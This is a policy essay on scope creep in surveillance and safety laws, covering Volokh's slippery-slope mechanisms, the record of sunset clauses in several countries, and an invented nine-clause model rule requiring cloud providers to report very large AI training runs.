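Laws on frontier AI developers are too new to have a record of later use, but the other seven kinds of control have one. For each, the table gives its aim, its later use, how it grew, the legal limit on it, and what effect that limit had.

| Control | Stated aim | Later use | Route of growth | Limit in the law | What the limit did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
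| Website blocking | Stop people coming across CSAM; in Russia, protect children | Copyright and trade marks in Britain; opposition news in Russia | British court orders; a new Russian statute | Britain: proof before a judge, but none for the original list. Russia: weak court review | British courts kept blocking to proven infringement; Russian courts did little |
| Communications records | Counter-terrorism and serious crime | Records of nearly all American calls; warnings to French file-sharers | A secret court ruling; later exceptions from the EU's highest court | Sunset clause in the US; Charter rights in the EU | Congress renewed the power until a leak; the EU court annulled the directive after eight years |
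| Access to encrypted data | Keep wiretaps working; fight serious crime | Broadband; Apple's online backups | A regulator's decision; a secret ministerial order | US exemption for encryption a carrier cannot undo; British necessity test and judicial approval | The US exemption held; American pressure narrowed the British order |
| Scanning of messages | Find CSAM and grooming | Same purpose, for twice as long | New legislation | Expiry date and purpose limitation | The permission lapsed and came back; the purpose held |
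| Scanning on devices | Find known CSAM; shield children from nude images | Apple's nudity filter spread from one app to many | Company decisions; a planned British act | Only company promises so far | Untested; Apple dropped its CSAM scanner |
| Age checks | Keep children off pornography | Self-harm content and social media; games and chatbots planned | New acts, then ministers' regulations | Regulations must address a "risk of harm" and pass both Houses | Little so far |
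| AI chips | Keep advanced computing from China's military | Limits on most countries, rented computing, revenue | Agency rules and a deal with two companies | Ban on licence fees | Did not prevent the 15% payments |
| Frontier AI developers | Prevent catastrophic accidents and misuse | None yet | Possibly new acts, EU delegated acts or cheaper computing | Definitions in statute; objections to EU changes | Untested |

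Russia's register is clearly a safety power that a government later turned on its critics, which is what people who warn about scope creep often have in mind. The FBI's searches for protesters come close. Most of the other new purposes were commercial or administrative, such as protecting film studios or raising revenue. Several controls kept their purpose but were extended to last longer, cover more people or apply to more technology.

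### How one control leads to another

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision you may like makes it materially more likely that others will make one you oppose. This can happen in several ways, most of which do not require anyone to act in bad faith.

The simplest mechanism is that once a system exists, adding a new use costs little. Volokh imagines a vote on putting police cameras on street lamps, where a proposal needs about 55% to pass. 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition or permanent storage, and 60% want all of it. Three in ten of those who want either kind of camera would vote no because they think it costs too much. The full system would therefore get 42% and fail, but the basic cameras would get 56% and pass. Once the cameras are up, cost is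 no longer an objection, so all 60% vote to add face recognition, and the voters who wanted only basic cameras have helped to bring about the result they least wanted.

Cleanfeed made copyright blocking easy in this way. Stored data can have the same effect. When a French agency wanted to warn file-sharers, it only had to ask internet providers for names they already held.

Volokh notes that a government could deliberately make the second step expensive, for instance by buying cameras that do not work with face recognition. During the pandemic, some engineers tried something similar with DP-3T, a contact-tracing design that kept records of encounters on people's phones. Fears about the reuse of central databases led to the design, according to a case study for REF, Britain's assessment of university research.

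Officials and judges can also reinterpret a definition. Volokh points out that legal rules are often vague at the edges, so few people object when a judge extends one slightly, and the next judge starts from the extended rule. The FCC's extension of wiretap duties to broadband resembles this, but the surveillance court's reading of "relevant" was one enormous step that the public could not see.

A legal decision may also change what people consider proper. In 1979 the US Supreme Court ruled that the police did not need a warrant to record the numbers a person dialled. Volokh observes that when Congress debated similar tracking of internet use in 2001, most people argued about whether the internet was like the telephone, and few asked whether the earlier decision was right. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), a law review article, describes a similar problem in privacy law generally. The law uses social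 norms to decide what counts as a violation, but people get used to doorbell cameras and smart glasses, so each small intrusion the law allows makes the next seem normal.

Delegated powers are easier to expand when few people are paying attention. Voters have little time for small changes, and Volokh adds that reporters seldom cover "the sixth or seventh step in the sequence". This helps explain how hundreds of British councils gained access to communications data in 2004, after the first attempt had caused an outcry. But Volokh did not look closely at administrative and executive decisions, which produced much of the growth in these cases.

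When people evade a control, its supporters often ask for another. In Volokh's example, some voters would rather keep marijuana legal, but once it is banned they prefer strict enforcement to seeing people flout the law. This happened with chip controls, first over the A800, then over middlemen and then over rented computing, and with Utah's rules on VPNs. Each extension may be reasonable, because a rule that anyone can avoid achieves little, but every new rule also has gaps.

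Finally, a temporary or exceptional measure can become the baseline for the next debate. Once companies had permission to scan European messages, supporters could present the expiry of that permission as a loss of protection for children. In *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi describes a Swedish law from the early 1970s that allowed preventive phone tapping of suspected foreign terrorists whom Sweden could not safely deport. It usually applied to no more than three people a year. After the murder of the prime minister Olof Palme in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending the law to citizens and decided against it. In 2007 the government gave the security service a much wider power and cited the old law as evidence that the power was not new.

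Volokh's remaining mechanisms are easier to suspect than to prove:

- **Equal treatment:** Once copyright owners could get websites blocked, it was harder to explain why trade mark owners could not.
- **Ease of administration:** Britain's planned limits on contact between children and strangers grew from popular services to every service with the relevant features, which is simpler to enforce.
- **Political power:** A new power creates a group that depends on it, as American intelligence agencies now depend on section 702.
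- **Momentum:** A victory makes a movement look strong. The British campaign to block CSAM on every phone may have gained from the success of the campaign for a social media ban, but voting records do not show why politicians changed their minds.

Naarttijärvi describes another kind of growth, in which the purpose stays the same but the safeguards weaken. In 2008, after a public backlash, Sweden barred the police from directing its signals intelligence agency's interception of cables. In 2013, Sweden let them do so again, on condition that they received no intelligence about matters under criminal investigation. It dropped that condition in 2019, though the police still could not use the intelligence in those investigations.

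Something similar happened to the EU's scanning law. According to Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal*, Parliament had earlier refused to let scanning continue without judicial review. In July 2026 it dropped that demand and asked only that encrypted messages be excluded. *EU Parliament revives child-abuse scanning bill* (Stan, 2026) reports that this exclusion satisfied neither side.

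### What stopped or narrowed a control

Court rulings had some of the firmest effects, but they were slow. Judges took five years to end South Korea's real-name rule and eight to annul the Data Retention Directive. Naarttijärvi finds that European courts have also been the main limit on Swedish surveillance, though they have mostly demanded better safeguards instead of forbidding it. After one such ruling, Sweden had prosecutors approve requests for phone records instead of the police.

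Expiry dates helped most when legislators already had a reason to resist. That reason was Snowden's leak for section 215 and an unpopular appointment for section 702. Even then, surveillance continued under existing orders. McDaniel reports that some members of Congress feared companies would challenge those orders and stop supplying information in the meantime, although advocates on all sides expected the challenges to fail.

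Company refusals are less dependable. Apple never launched its CSAM scanner, but BT kept Cleanfeed running after saying it would cancel the project if pressure to extend it became too great. Apple avoided building a way into its encrypted backups by withdrawing them from Britain, but its British customers lost the protection anyway.

Public opposition can defeat a control quickly, as it did with Britain's first order on council access to communications data, but a narrower version of that order followed within two years. Technical failure helped to end the Clipper chip and the NSA's second phone records programme. Ministers abandoned Britain's first age checks because of an administrative mistake, but Parliament revived them four years later. A control that has been defeated or abandoned may therefore return, especially if the problem behind it remains.

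One of the longest-lasting limits is a specific exemption in a statute, CALEA's limit on decryption.

### How often do safety laws grow?

These cases can't show how often controls outgrow their purpose, because they are all cases that journalists, campaigners or judges had already noticed. Suppose legislatures adopt 1,000 controls and 50 outgrow their purpose. If the press covers 40 of those 50 and only 10 of the other 950, then 80% of the controls in the news will have outgrown their purpose, although the true rate is 5%. Secrecy can instead make the rate look too low. Anyone who counted cases in 2012, for example, would have missed the secret bulk collection of American phone records.

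Popular examples can also misstate a law's original scope. BEEP's *Technology and “Mission Creep”*, a teaching page from the University of Bristol, says that Britain's RIPA was intended to prevent serious crime and terrorism, but the Act covered more than that from the start.

A fair sample would start with every control that a country adopted in, say, 2005, including obscure ones. Researchers would pick a hundred at random and record the aim of each from the debates at the time, before looking at what happened next. They would then check for growth in all five directions over twenty years, and count controls that shrank or expired as carefully as those that grew. They would also need a comparison group, such as food safety laws, because legislatures amend most laws eventually.

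Germany has the beginnings of such a list. In a study for the federal government, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law counted 3,228 surveillance powers and variants, according to heise online's *Monitoring*. Their new public database contains 5,256 powers as of the end of 2025, according to the Max Planck Society's *A Tool for Democratic Transparency* (2026). The researchers may have counted more fully the second time, so the higher total does not show that Germany added 2,000 powers.

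The database also omits how often authorities use each power. For the earlier study, the intelligence services refused to provide figures, and many police systems did not record the legal basis for a measure. But the institute plans to update the database every year, so a later researcher could track what happened to the powers that existed in 2025, including any that no longer exist.

A survey of website blocking came closer to testing the general claim. The OpenNet Initiative (2007), a group of university researchers, tested for filtering in 41 countries and found it in at least 25. Most of those blocked a broad range of subjects, which the group took as a sign that filtering systems "generally expand beyond their initial mandate". One round of tests cannot show expansion, because a government may have blocked all those subjects from the start. The group also did little testing in the United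 States, Canada, Australia and several European countries, some of which had narrower systems. Repeated tests would be more informative, for example in Russia, where the group found no evidence of filtering in 2007, though it had tested only some Moscow providers.

Covid apps provide a better sample in one respect, because governments introduced them at about the same time for the same purpose. *Lessons from the App Store* (Mevsimler, 2023), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, looked at a cross-section of 34 countries and names four where the apps or their data found other uses. Police in Singapore and Germany used app data in investigations, companies in the United States bought some of the data, and India turned its app into a wider health data system. Those four are about 12% of the sample, but the study gives them as examples and did not try to count every case. Many of the apps were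 also short-lived, which left less time for new uses.

The evidence suggests that measures like these outgrow their purpose often enough for legislators to plan for it, but it does not support a reliable estimate of how often. Volokh called for case studies of apparent slippery slopes where the expansion did not happen. The Internet Watch Foundation's blocklist would be a good case to study, since it still covers only child abuse material after more than twenty years.

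### The reply from democratic consent

Even a reliable rate of growth would not show how much of the growth was harmful. Most British parents who answered the government's consultation wanted a higher minimum age for social media. Congress openly voted to use section 702 against the drug trade. If a tool works against one danger, elected legislators should be free to decide that it is worth using against another. Function creep, as Koops defines it, is a much weaker charge once people have debated the change.

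A slippery slope can also lead to a result that people welcome. Volokh cites a Vermont court that held that same-sex couples must receive the benefits of marriage, partly because the legislature had already allowed them to adopt children and had banned discrimination against them. Supporters of that result are unlikely to regret that legislators took those earlier steps.

This answer works well for the Online Safety Act, which Parliament debated at length, but poorly for the renewals of section 215, because many members of Congress did not know what they were renewing. Sweden falls between the two. The public objected loudly to cable interception in 2008 and won a clear boundary, but Naarttijärvi notes that technical changes to safeguards attract less attention. People who accepted the power because of the boundary did not necessarily agree to removing the boundary.

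In the street camera case, a majority supports each step, but voters would have rejected the full system if it had been proposed at the start. The second vote is still legitimate because the cost has fallen, but the sponsors of the first step cannot honestly promise that it will go no further. Majority support also does not settle whether a measure violates the rights of the people who lost the vote.

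### How AI rules compare

Rules on AI share most of the features that helped older controls to grow. A record of who rents computing power would be useful to tax inspectors, and words such as "significant" leave room for interpretation. The US Commerce Department and the European Commission can change important thresholds without new legislation. Developers can avoid a compute threshold by training smaller models, which gives officials a reason to ask for wider controls. Volokh expects existing law to influence opinion most on subjects that seem to need expert judgement, and AI is one of them.

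An important difference is that the AI rules apply to a small number of companies, which know what the law requires of them and can afford to challenge it. Phone customers did not know that the NSA had their records. A safety plan also contains far less about ordinary people than a database of their calls does. Most Californians would lose nothing if the state required another report from large developers each year.

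But regulating only a few companies also removes some protection against the rules expanding. Few voters will campaign for an AI company's right to keep its test results private, and a large developer may welcome a rule that hurts smaller competitors more. The privacy rights that defeated data retention give a company a weaker defence against an audit. The number of companies may not stay small either, because cheaper computing will bring more of them over a fixed threshold. Some proposals already reach much further, such as the Sanders and Casar bill, which would ban possessing certain systems.

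AI rules also lack a settled definition of the danger. The list of known abuse images grows, but the kind of image it covers changes little. Nobody can confidently predict which abilities will make a model dangerous in 2030, so an AI law that never changed might soon miss the main risk.

The prospect that a law will expand can also do harm, because a legislator who would support incident reports may vote against them for fear that they might lead to licensing. Volokh calls this the "slippery slope inefficiency" and argues that a firm legal barrier to the later step can make people more willing to take the first. Supporters of a narrow AI rule therefore have as much reason as its critics to want strong limits in the text.

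## Drafting AI safety rules that keep to their purpose

The best-known way to keep a safety law within its purpose is to give it an expiry date, known as a sunset clause. Sunset clauses had mixed results for section 215 and the EU's scanning law. They have a longer record in counter-terrorism law and in the running of government agencies, although researchers have published few empirical studies of that record.

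### Britain's temporary act

On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later, the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law. It let police hold suspects for up to seven days and let ministers bar people from Great Britain. The Act was to lapse after six months unless Parliament renewed it. Parliament renewed it, then replaced it with similar acts in 1976, 1984 and 1989, and moved to yearly renewals. The *Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1989 (Continuance) Order 2000* (2000), which both Houses approved, was one of the last renewals. The Terrorism Act 2000 then made most of the powers permanent. It took full effect in 2001, after 26 years of temporary acts.

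Their reach grew as well. The first act dealt with terrorism connected with Northern Ireland. Parliament later extended some of the powers to international terrorism, and the 2000 Act covers terrorism of every kind. Two parts of the 1989 Act expired in March 1998, but ministers revived them by order in June 1999.

Renewing a law isn't a failure if the danger is still there, as it was in Britain for most of those years. In an international study, the legal scholar John Finn found that anti-terrorism laws very rarely expire (cited in Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, 2022). Finn would judge a sunset clause by whether it gives legislators better information and a proper debate, not by how many laws it ends.

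Britain's later terrorism laws also did badly on that test. Only four members of the House of Lords spoke in a 2003 debate on renewing the indefinite detention of foreign suspects, and one was the minister proposing it. Thirteen MPs attended the first renewal debate on control orders, which restricted where suspects could go and whom they could meet. A committee later spent 32 minutes deciding whether to keep the orders' successor for another five years.

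### Australia's repeated extensions

Australia adopted control orders, preventative detention and wider police search powers after the London bombings of 2005, and set them to expire after ten years. *Counter-Terrorism and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2023* (Ferris, 2023), a briefing for members of Parliament, lists five extensions: to 2018, 2021, 2022, 2023 and, under the 2023 bill, December 2026.

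Official reviewers disagreed about whether Australia should keep its control order and preventative detention powers. The independent monitor of the country's security laws recommended repealing both in his report for 2011–12, and a 2013 review for the federal and state governments also recommended ending preventative detention. In 2017, another monitor advised keeping all the powers. Parliament kept them regardless of the advice. The government's explanatory memorandum gave no justification for the 12-month extension to December 2023. The attorney-general later told a Senate committee that ministers needed more time to act on a review, so a review that should have informed the decision became a reason to delay it.

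In August 2026 the Australian Attorney-General's *Bolstering Australia's Counter-Terrorism Laws* (2026) announced a bill to keep the powers for three more years, until 7 December 2029 according to a speech by Andrew Wallace MP. The bill would also let police get electronic surveillance warrants while they consider seeking a control order against a serious terrorist offender. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Australian Government Passes Yet Another Swag of "Fascist-Ready" Counterterrorism Laws* (2026) reported on 20 November that the government had passed a counter-terrorism bill, probably this one.

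Other Australian powers have gone the same way:

- In 2021 Parliament let police disrupt data, monitor criminal networks and take over online accounts under new warrants. Julian Leeser MP told Parliament that these powers would expire on 4 September 2026 and that a bill would extend them. OPAX's *Crimes and Other Legislation Amendment (Omnibus No. 1) Bill 2026* (2026) lists that bill as passed by 26 August.
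- The intelligence agency ASIO has been able to compel people to answer questions since 2003. The PJCIS (2026), a parliamentary committee, reported in February on a bill to make this power permanent. The government restored an expiry date before the bill passed, according to a senator quoted in Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *ASIO's "Police State" Compulsory Questioning Regime Has Been Expanded*, but the bill also widened the power.
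- The Tasmanian Government (2025) acknowledged that the state had never used either of its two 2005 terrorism acts. The Parliament of Tasmania's *Terrorism Legislation (Extension) Act 2025* (2025) kept both until the end of 2030.

An unused power may still be worth having in an emergency. But if reviewers take use of a power as evidence that it is needed, and lack of use as evidence only that nobody has needed it yet, no evidence could count against renewing it.

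### A refusal in Canada

Canada's Parliament let two anti-terrorism powers expire. After the September 11 attacks, it had allowed judges to compel witnesses to answer questions about terrorism at investigative hearings, and police to arrest people to prevent an attack. The powers would expire in early 2007 unless both Houses voted to extend them. The Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary for Bill S-7* says that nobody had held an investigative hearing by then and that there was no reported use of preventive arrest. The House of Commons rejected a three-year extension by 159 votes to 124.

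The refusal was less well informed than it should have been. IRPP's *Better Late Than Never* points out that Parliament's full review of the law was late and finished in March 2007, just after the vote. Parliament brought both powers back in 2013, though critics quoted by Americas Quarterly saw no need for them.

### Texas and its agencies

Sunset clauses have ended far more in Texas, where they apply mainly to state agencies. Under a 1977 law, an agency closes on a set date unless the legislature votes to continue it. A permanent commission with its own staff reviews each agency first. The Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. They led the state to abolish 42 agencies and programmes outright (about 7% of reviews), and to abolish another 54 (about 9%) and move or merge their work.

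These are the commission's own figures, and an "abolished" agency's work can continue elsewhere. In 2025 the legislature ended the Texas Lottery Commission by declining to pass a bill to continue it, but another department took over the lottery. The reviews also changed much of what survived. In two recent sessions the state dropped 68 kinds of licence and permit, including those for guard dog trainers.

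Texas probably gets more from its deadlines because a report is ready before each one. It also helps that politicians don't expect to be blamed for a mass killing if they deregulate an occupation such as guard dog training. Such reviews are expensive, though, and Molloy and colleagues cite a 1990 survey that found 12 American states had given them up, partly because of the cost and lobbying by affected interest groups.

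Legislators would fear the consequences of letting an AI safety rule lapse, as they do with counter-terrorism powers. But the companies covered by the rule can afford to argue against it, as can those covered by a Texas licensing law. AI safety rules may therefore be renewed somewhat less often than counter-terrorism powers, which have high renewal rates.

### What a temporary law can test

The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás studies sunset clauses and experimental laws, which are temporary laws that try a rule on a limited group or area so that legislators can learn from the result. Critics say that both make the law unpredictable. In *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, Ranchordás (2015) replies that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep up with society, and that this gives people more certainty in the long run.

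Her later article, *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (Ranchordás, 2021), borrows methods from field experiments to make such laws more transparent and objective. For an AI rule, this would mean choosing the measures of success before anyone sees the results.

She also argued, in *The Innovation State* (2015), that regulators should experiment in favour of innovation when they are unsure which rule is best, but not when they are unsure about risks to public health or safety. AI rules often involve both kinds of uncertainty. Legislators may not know whether a model could help cause an epidemic, or whether collecting data from cloud companies would help prevent one. A temporary law is better suited to uncertainty about the data collection than to uncertainty about the model's risk.

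### Safeguards proposed for computing controls

Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on computing, also suggest limits on them. They would exempt small-scale computing and computing unrelated to AI, and use technical means to protect privacy where a control might expose personal information. They would reserve the most forceful controls for dangers that a government has to stop in advance. They want officials to revisit thresholds regularly and to work under procedural safeguards such as public consultation and court review.

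These principles are sensible, but much depends on how the rules are worded. A requirement to revisit a threshold, for example, leaves the control in force while officials review it. Of the recent American texts, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act has a sunset clause, but California's SB 53 does not.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, by contrast, recommends that legislators let agencies update AI rules quickly, because technology makes the rules outdated. Its best example is the American control on supercomputer exports. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. It had to raise this threshold repeatedly, and by the end of 2000 the threshold was 85 billion, about 436 times as high. If each change had needed an act of Congress, American companies might have spent years unable to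 export ordinary computers.

But all those changes narrowed the control. An agency can be free to narrow a rule without being free to widen it, and the model below relies on that difference.

### A model rule for very large training runs

The following nine-clause rule is invented. It would require cloud providers to tell a government body, here called the AI Safety Office, when a customer trains a very large AI model.

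> Clause 1. The only purpose of this Act is to let the Office know who is training a very large AI model, so that the Office can check their precautions against an accident or misuse that could kill more than 50 people. Nobody may use a power in this Act for any other purpose.

American chip controls originally targeted weapons and human rights abuses, but their list of dangers now includes disinformation. A death threshold is harder to stretch than a phrase such as "national security". The misspecification article recommends purpose clauses because judges rely on them when a term is unclear, though it acknowledges little evidence on how well they work. A purpose clause can also widen a law if it tells judges to interpret the text broadly, so this one is closed. An official could still claim that almost any capable model might contribute to 50 deaths, and judges may be reluctant to disagree.

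> Clause 2. A cloud provider must report a customer that is using, or has said it will use, more than 10^26 operations to train one general-purpose AI model, if the computing would cost more than $100 million. The report must give the customer's name, the location of the chips, the dates of the training run and the estimated number of operations, and nothing else.

Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined them too loosely. It covered any car that used AI and sensors to drive itself without active human control. According to the misspecification article, that technically included many new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace the law. A cost test like the one in SB 1047 keeps a rule from covering more systems as computing gets cheaper.

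Suppose a company rents 40,000 H100 chips to train a model, and each chip performs 4 x 10^14 useful operations a second. The training run will reach the threshold in about 72 days. If the company declares the run at the start, the Office will know about it in time. If the company does not declare it, the provider cannot easily tell training from other heavy use. The provider can ask, and the law can make a false answer an offence, but the model may be finished by then.

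A company could also split a run of 1.2 x 10^26 operations equally between three providers, so that none of them would see enough to report. This is technically harder than training in one place, but possible. Providers could detect it by pooling their customer records, but that would create the kind of database the rule is meant to avoid. The rule would also not cover a small but dangerous model.

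> Clause 3. Before the Act takes effect, the Office must publish a finding that the reports are necessary. The finding must describe at least three less intrusive measures, including reports by developers alone, and give evidence that each would work less well. A provider or customer may ask a court to overturn the finding.

Britain's 2026 power over internet services lets a minister cite a "risk of harm" without publishing evidence for it. Here, the Office would have to explain why it isn't enough for developers to disclose information about their models, as several states already require. It could argue that a developer who wants to hide a run won't report it, and that a cloud provider has less to gain from hiding it. That is plausible, but the Office should have to say which runs it expects to find this way, because the case for the law is weak if it can't.

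Officials may choose weak alternatives and reject them at length, so the clause names the most serious alternative, and a company can challenge the finding in court. Because judges often defer to governments on security, publishing the finding may do more good than suing over it.

> Clause 4. Nobody may use a report, or any record a provider creates to prepare one, for tax, trade, immigration, competition or any other purpose outside clause 1. This applies despite any other law, including the law on criminal investigations. A court may not admit such a record as evidence in any other case.

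The clause includes the words "despite any other law" because a general criminal code overrode the promise about TraceTogether data. It also covers the provider's own records, since otherwise the police could ask the company for what they could not get from the Office. The police could still obtain ordinary billing records with a warrant, as they can now, so the ban does not make cloud customers immune from investigation.

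A ban on using safety reports to pursue other offences will be hard to keep. Sooner or later a report will contain evidence of a large fraud or a breach of sanctions, and the public will not easily understand why officials must ignore it. Legislators could make an exception for threats to life, but they should write it at the start, when they can think calmly, rather than after a murder.

> Clause 5. The Office may see a customer's code, training data or model weights only if a judge finds reasonable grounds to suspect a danger described in clause 1, and finds that no less intrusive step would settle the matter. The judge must hear the customer first. If warning the customer would defeat the purpose of the inspection, a special advocate must argue the customer's side instead.

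The American surveillance court heard only the government's side on bulk phone records. A special advocate is a lawyer who can see secret evidence and argue against the government when the person affected cannot be there. Australia's 2013 review suggested a similar role for control order cases.

A judge may still approve every request, because few judges can tell from a description of a model whether it is dangerous. An independent technical adviser would help. Publishing the number of refusals each year would also help, although a low number could mean either that the judge is lax or that the Office asks only when it has good grounds.

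> Clause 6. The reports succeed if, over three years, they cover at least 90% of the training runs above the threshold that later become known, and reveal at least one such run that the Office would not otherwise have discovered in time to act. Providers and the Office must supply the figures in one standard form, and a provider that does not must pay a penalty.

The EU evaluated its scanning law with incomplete and incompatible figures, and extended it anyway. Setting the measures in advance makes it harder to declare success by choosing whichever number looks best. The clause measures what the Office learns instead of how many disasters it prevents, because if three years passed without a disaster, that might have happened without the law too.

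These measures have weaknesses too. If only 12 runs become known, failing to report two of them would lower a provider's rate to 83%, so a single clerical error could decide the result. Runs that nobody discovers are not counted. Ranchordás's field experiments suggest comparing providers that start reporting at once with others that start a year later, but there are too few large providers for a reliable comparison, and customers with something to hide would know to use those not yet reporting.

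> Clause 7. This Act expires on 31 December 2030. The legislature may renew it for up to three years at a time, by an act that deals with nothing else. An independent reviewer with access to all the records must publish a report at least six months before each expiry date.

A separate act makes members vote on the power itself rather than on a defence bill that contains it. The reviewer needs access to the records so that members are informed when they vote on renewal, as many were not with section 215. The deadline is based on Canada's experience. The calendar date is meant to address a complaint by Molloy and colleagues about drafting. Canada's powers were due to end on the fifteenth day that Parliament sat after a certain date, and few members of the public could have worked out when that was.

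Legislators cannot bind their successors, however. A future majority could repeal this clause, or ignore the reviewer and quickly extend the Act. They would at least have to do so openly, but Australia's record suggests that this might not stop them.

> Clause 8. No minister or agency may postpone the expiry date, revive the Act after it has ended, lower a threshold or require more information. The Office may raise a threshold.

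This clause is a response to Britain's revival order of 1999 and its Coronavirus Act 2020, which let ministers postpone the expiry of the Act's provisions by regulation. The Office could raise the threshold repeatedly, as happened with the supercomputer threshold, but only the legislature could widen the rule.

This would make the Office slower to respond. After Nvidia designed chips to fall just outside the 2022 export rule, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said of any further attempt, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The Office could not act that fast. If better algorithms allow a much smaller training run to produce a dangerous model, it would have to wait for legislators to change the rule, which might take a year. For a reporting duty this delay seems acceptable, because the Office can warn the public and ask companies for information in the meantime. It would be harder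 to accept for a rule that was the only thing preventing an attack.

> Clause 9. The Office and providers must delete each report after 12 months. Within 30 days of the Act's end, they must delete any remaining reports and remove the software they built to produce them, and an outside auditor must confirm that they have done both. The Office may keep records for an investigation that is already open, for no more than one year. It may also keep statistics that identify nobody.

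The one-year limit avoids the open-ended exception that kept section 215 in use after it expired. The software should be removed as well as the data because, as with Cleanfeed, a new use would be easier to argue for if every provider already had it installed.

The clause should make a revival slower and more expensive, but it will not prevent one. No auditor can be sure of finding every copy, and officials may still remember what they have read. Providers will also keep much of the software because they need to measure usage to send bills. Deletion also destroys evidence that could show whether the Office abused its powers, so the reviewer must finish examining the records before they are deleted.

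### Objections to expiry dates

The danger from AI may last much longer than any of these terms. Rules on handling plutonium don't expire after three years, and a legislature distracted by an election could let a vital protection lapse by accident. Shorter terms raise that risk because they require more votes. If a legislature has a 95% chance of renewing a law at each vote, keeping the law for 12 years takes three votes with three-year terms, and the chance of a gap is about one in seven. Six-year terms take only one vote, which lowers the chance to one in twenty.

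Counter-terrorism laws suggest that legislators seldom let a security power expire, but section 702 lapsed in 2026 even though most members of Congress wanted some version of it. A better answer to the risk of a lapse is to put expiry dates only on intrusive powers. A duty to publish a safety plan reveals little about anyone and has few other uses, so it can be permanent, with regular reviews. A power to collect customer records or inspect model weights has many other uses, so it should expire. If legislators then failed to renew that power, developers would still have to follow their safety plans.

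This division works less well when the permanent duty depends on the temporary power. A limit on the size of models, for instance, would have little effect once officials could no longer find out how large a training run was. Legislators who think such a limit is justified would need to give the reporting power a longer term and accept a greater risk that it will spread beyond its purpose.

Companies may also try to wait out a temporary rule. A developer that must spend $500 million on secure buildings has good reason to delay if the law might end in 18 months. Child-protection groups have made much the same point about the EU's scanning law. The objection is weak against the model rule, because filing a report is cheap and a developer that postponed a training run for a year would fall behind its competitors. For expensive duties, a longer term would help, as would deciding on renewal a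 year before the rule expires. Australia's repeated short extensions left little time to plan.

International agreements are harder to reconcile with expiry dates. If two governments agree to report large training runs to each other, neither will want to depend on a vote in the other's legislature every three years. But treaties can have end dates too. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a term of ten years and allowed one extension of up to five. A national law could expire with the treaty it carries out, and keep the ban on other uses of the data. The legislature would then review the power less often, which is a loss, but a country that let its inspection powers lapse before the treaty ended would break its promise to the other.

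The most difficult objection to requiring a finding of necessity is that legislators who insisted on proof of past harm would regulate AI only after the first disaster. They would have no count of earlier AI catastrophes to rely on, as a government has with burglaries when it decides whether to install street cameras.

Necessity does not require that, though. Under clause 3 the Office has to compare ways of dealing with a stated danger. It can use test results, near misses and expert judgement, but it cannot rely on the mere possibility of a disaster. If a danger appears too suddenly for any comparison, an emergency law could start without a full finding, provided it ends much sooner, perhaps after six months.

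Britain's 1974 Act, which also began with a six-month term, is a warning about that compromise. Short terms may even weaken scrutiny, because frequent votes become routine and six months is too short to gather evidence. Molloy and colleagues also note that a sunset clause can help a government pass a law that legislators would otherwise have refused. Legislators accept the law because it is temporary, and put off the real argument until a renewal debate that hardly anyone attends.

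An emergency rule should therefore allow only one renewal on the lower standard of proof. After a year, the government would have to publish the finding it had skipped and bring in an ordinary bill, with the independent report and separate vote that clause 7 requires. A year should be long enough to collect evidence of a real danger. The government might still lack proof if, for example, the only people who understood the danger worked for a company that would not share its tests. Legislators could then reasonably grant a narrow power to obtain those tests before deciding on anything wider.
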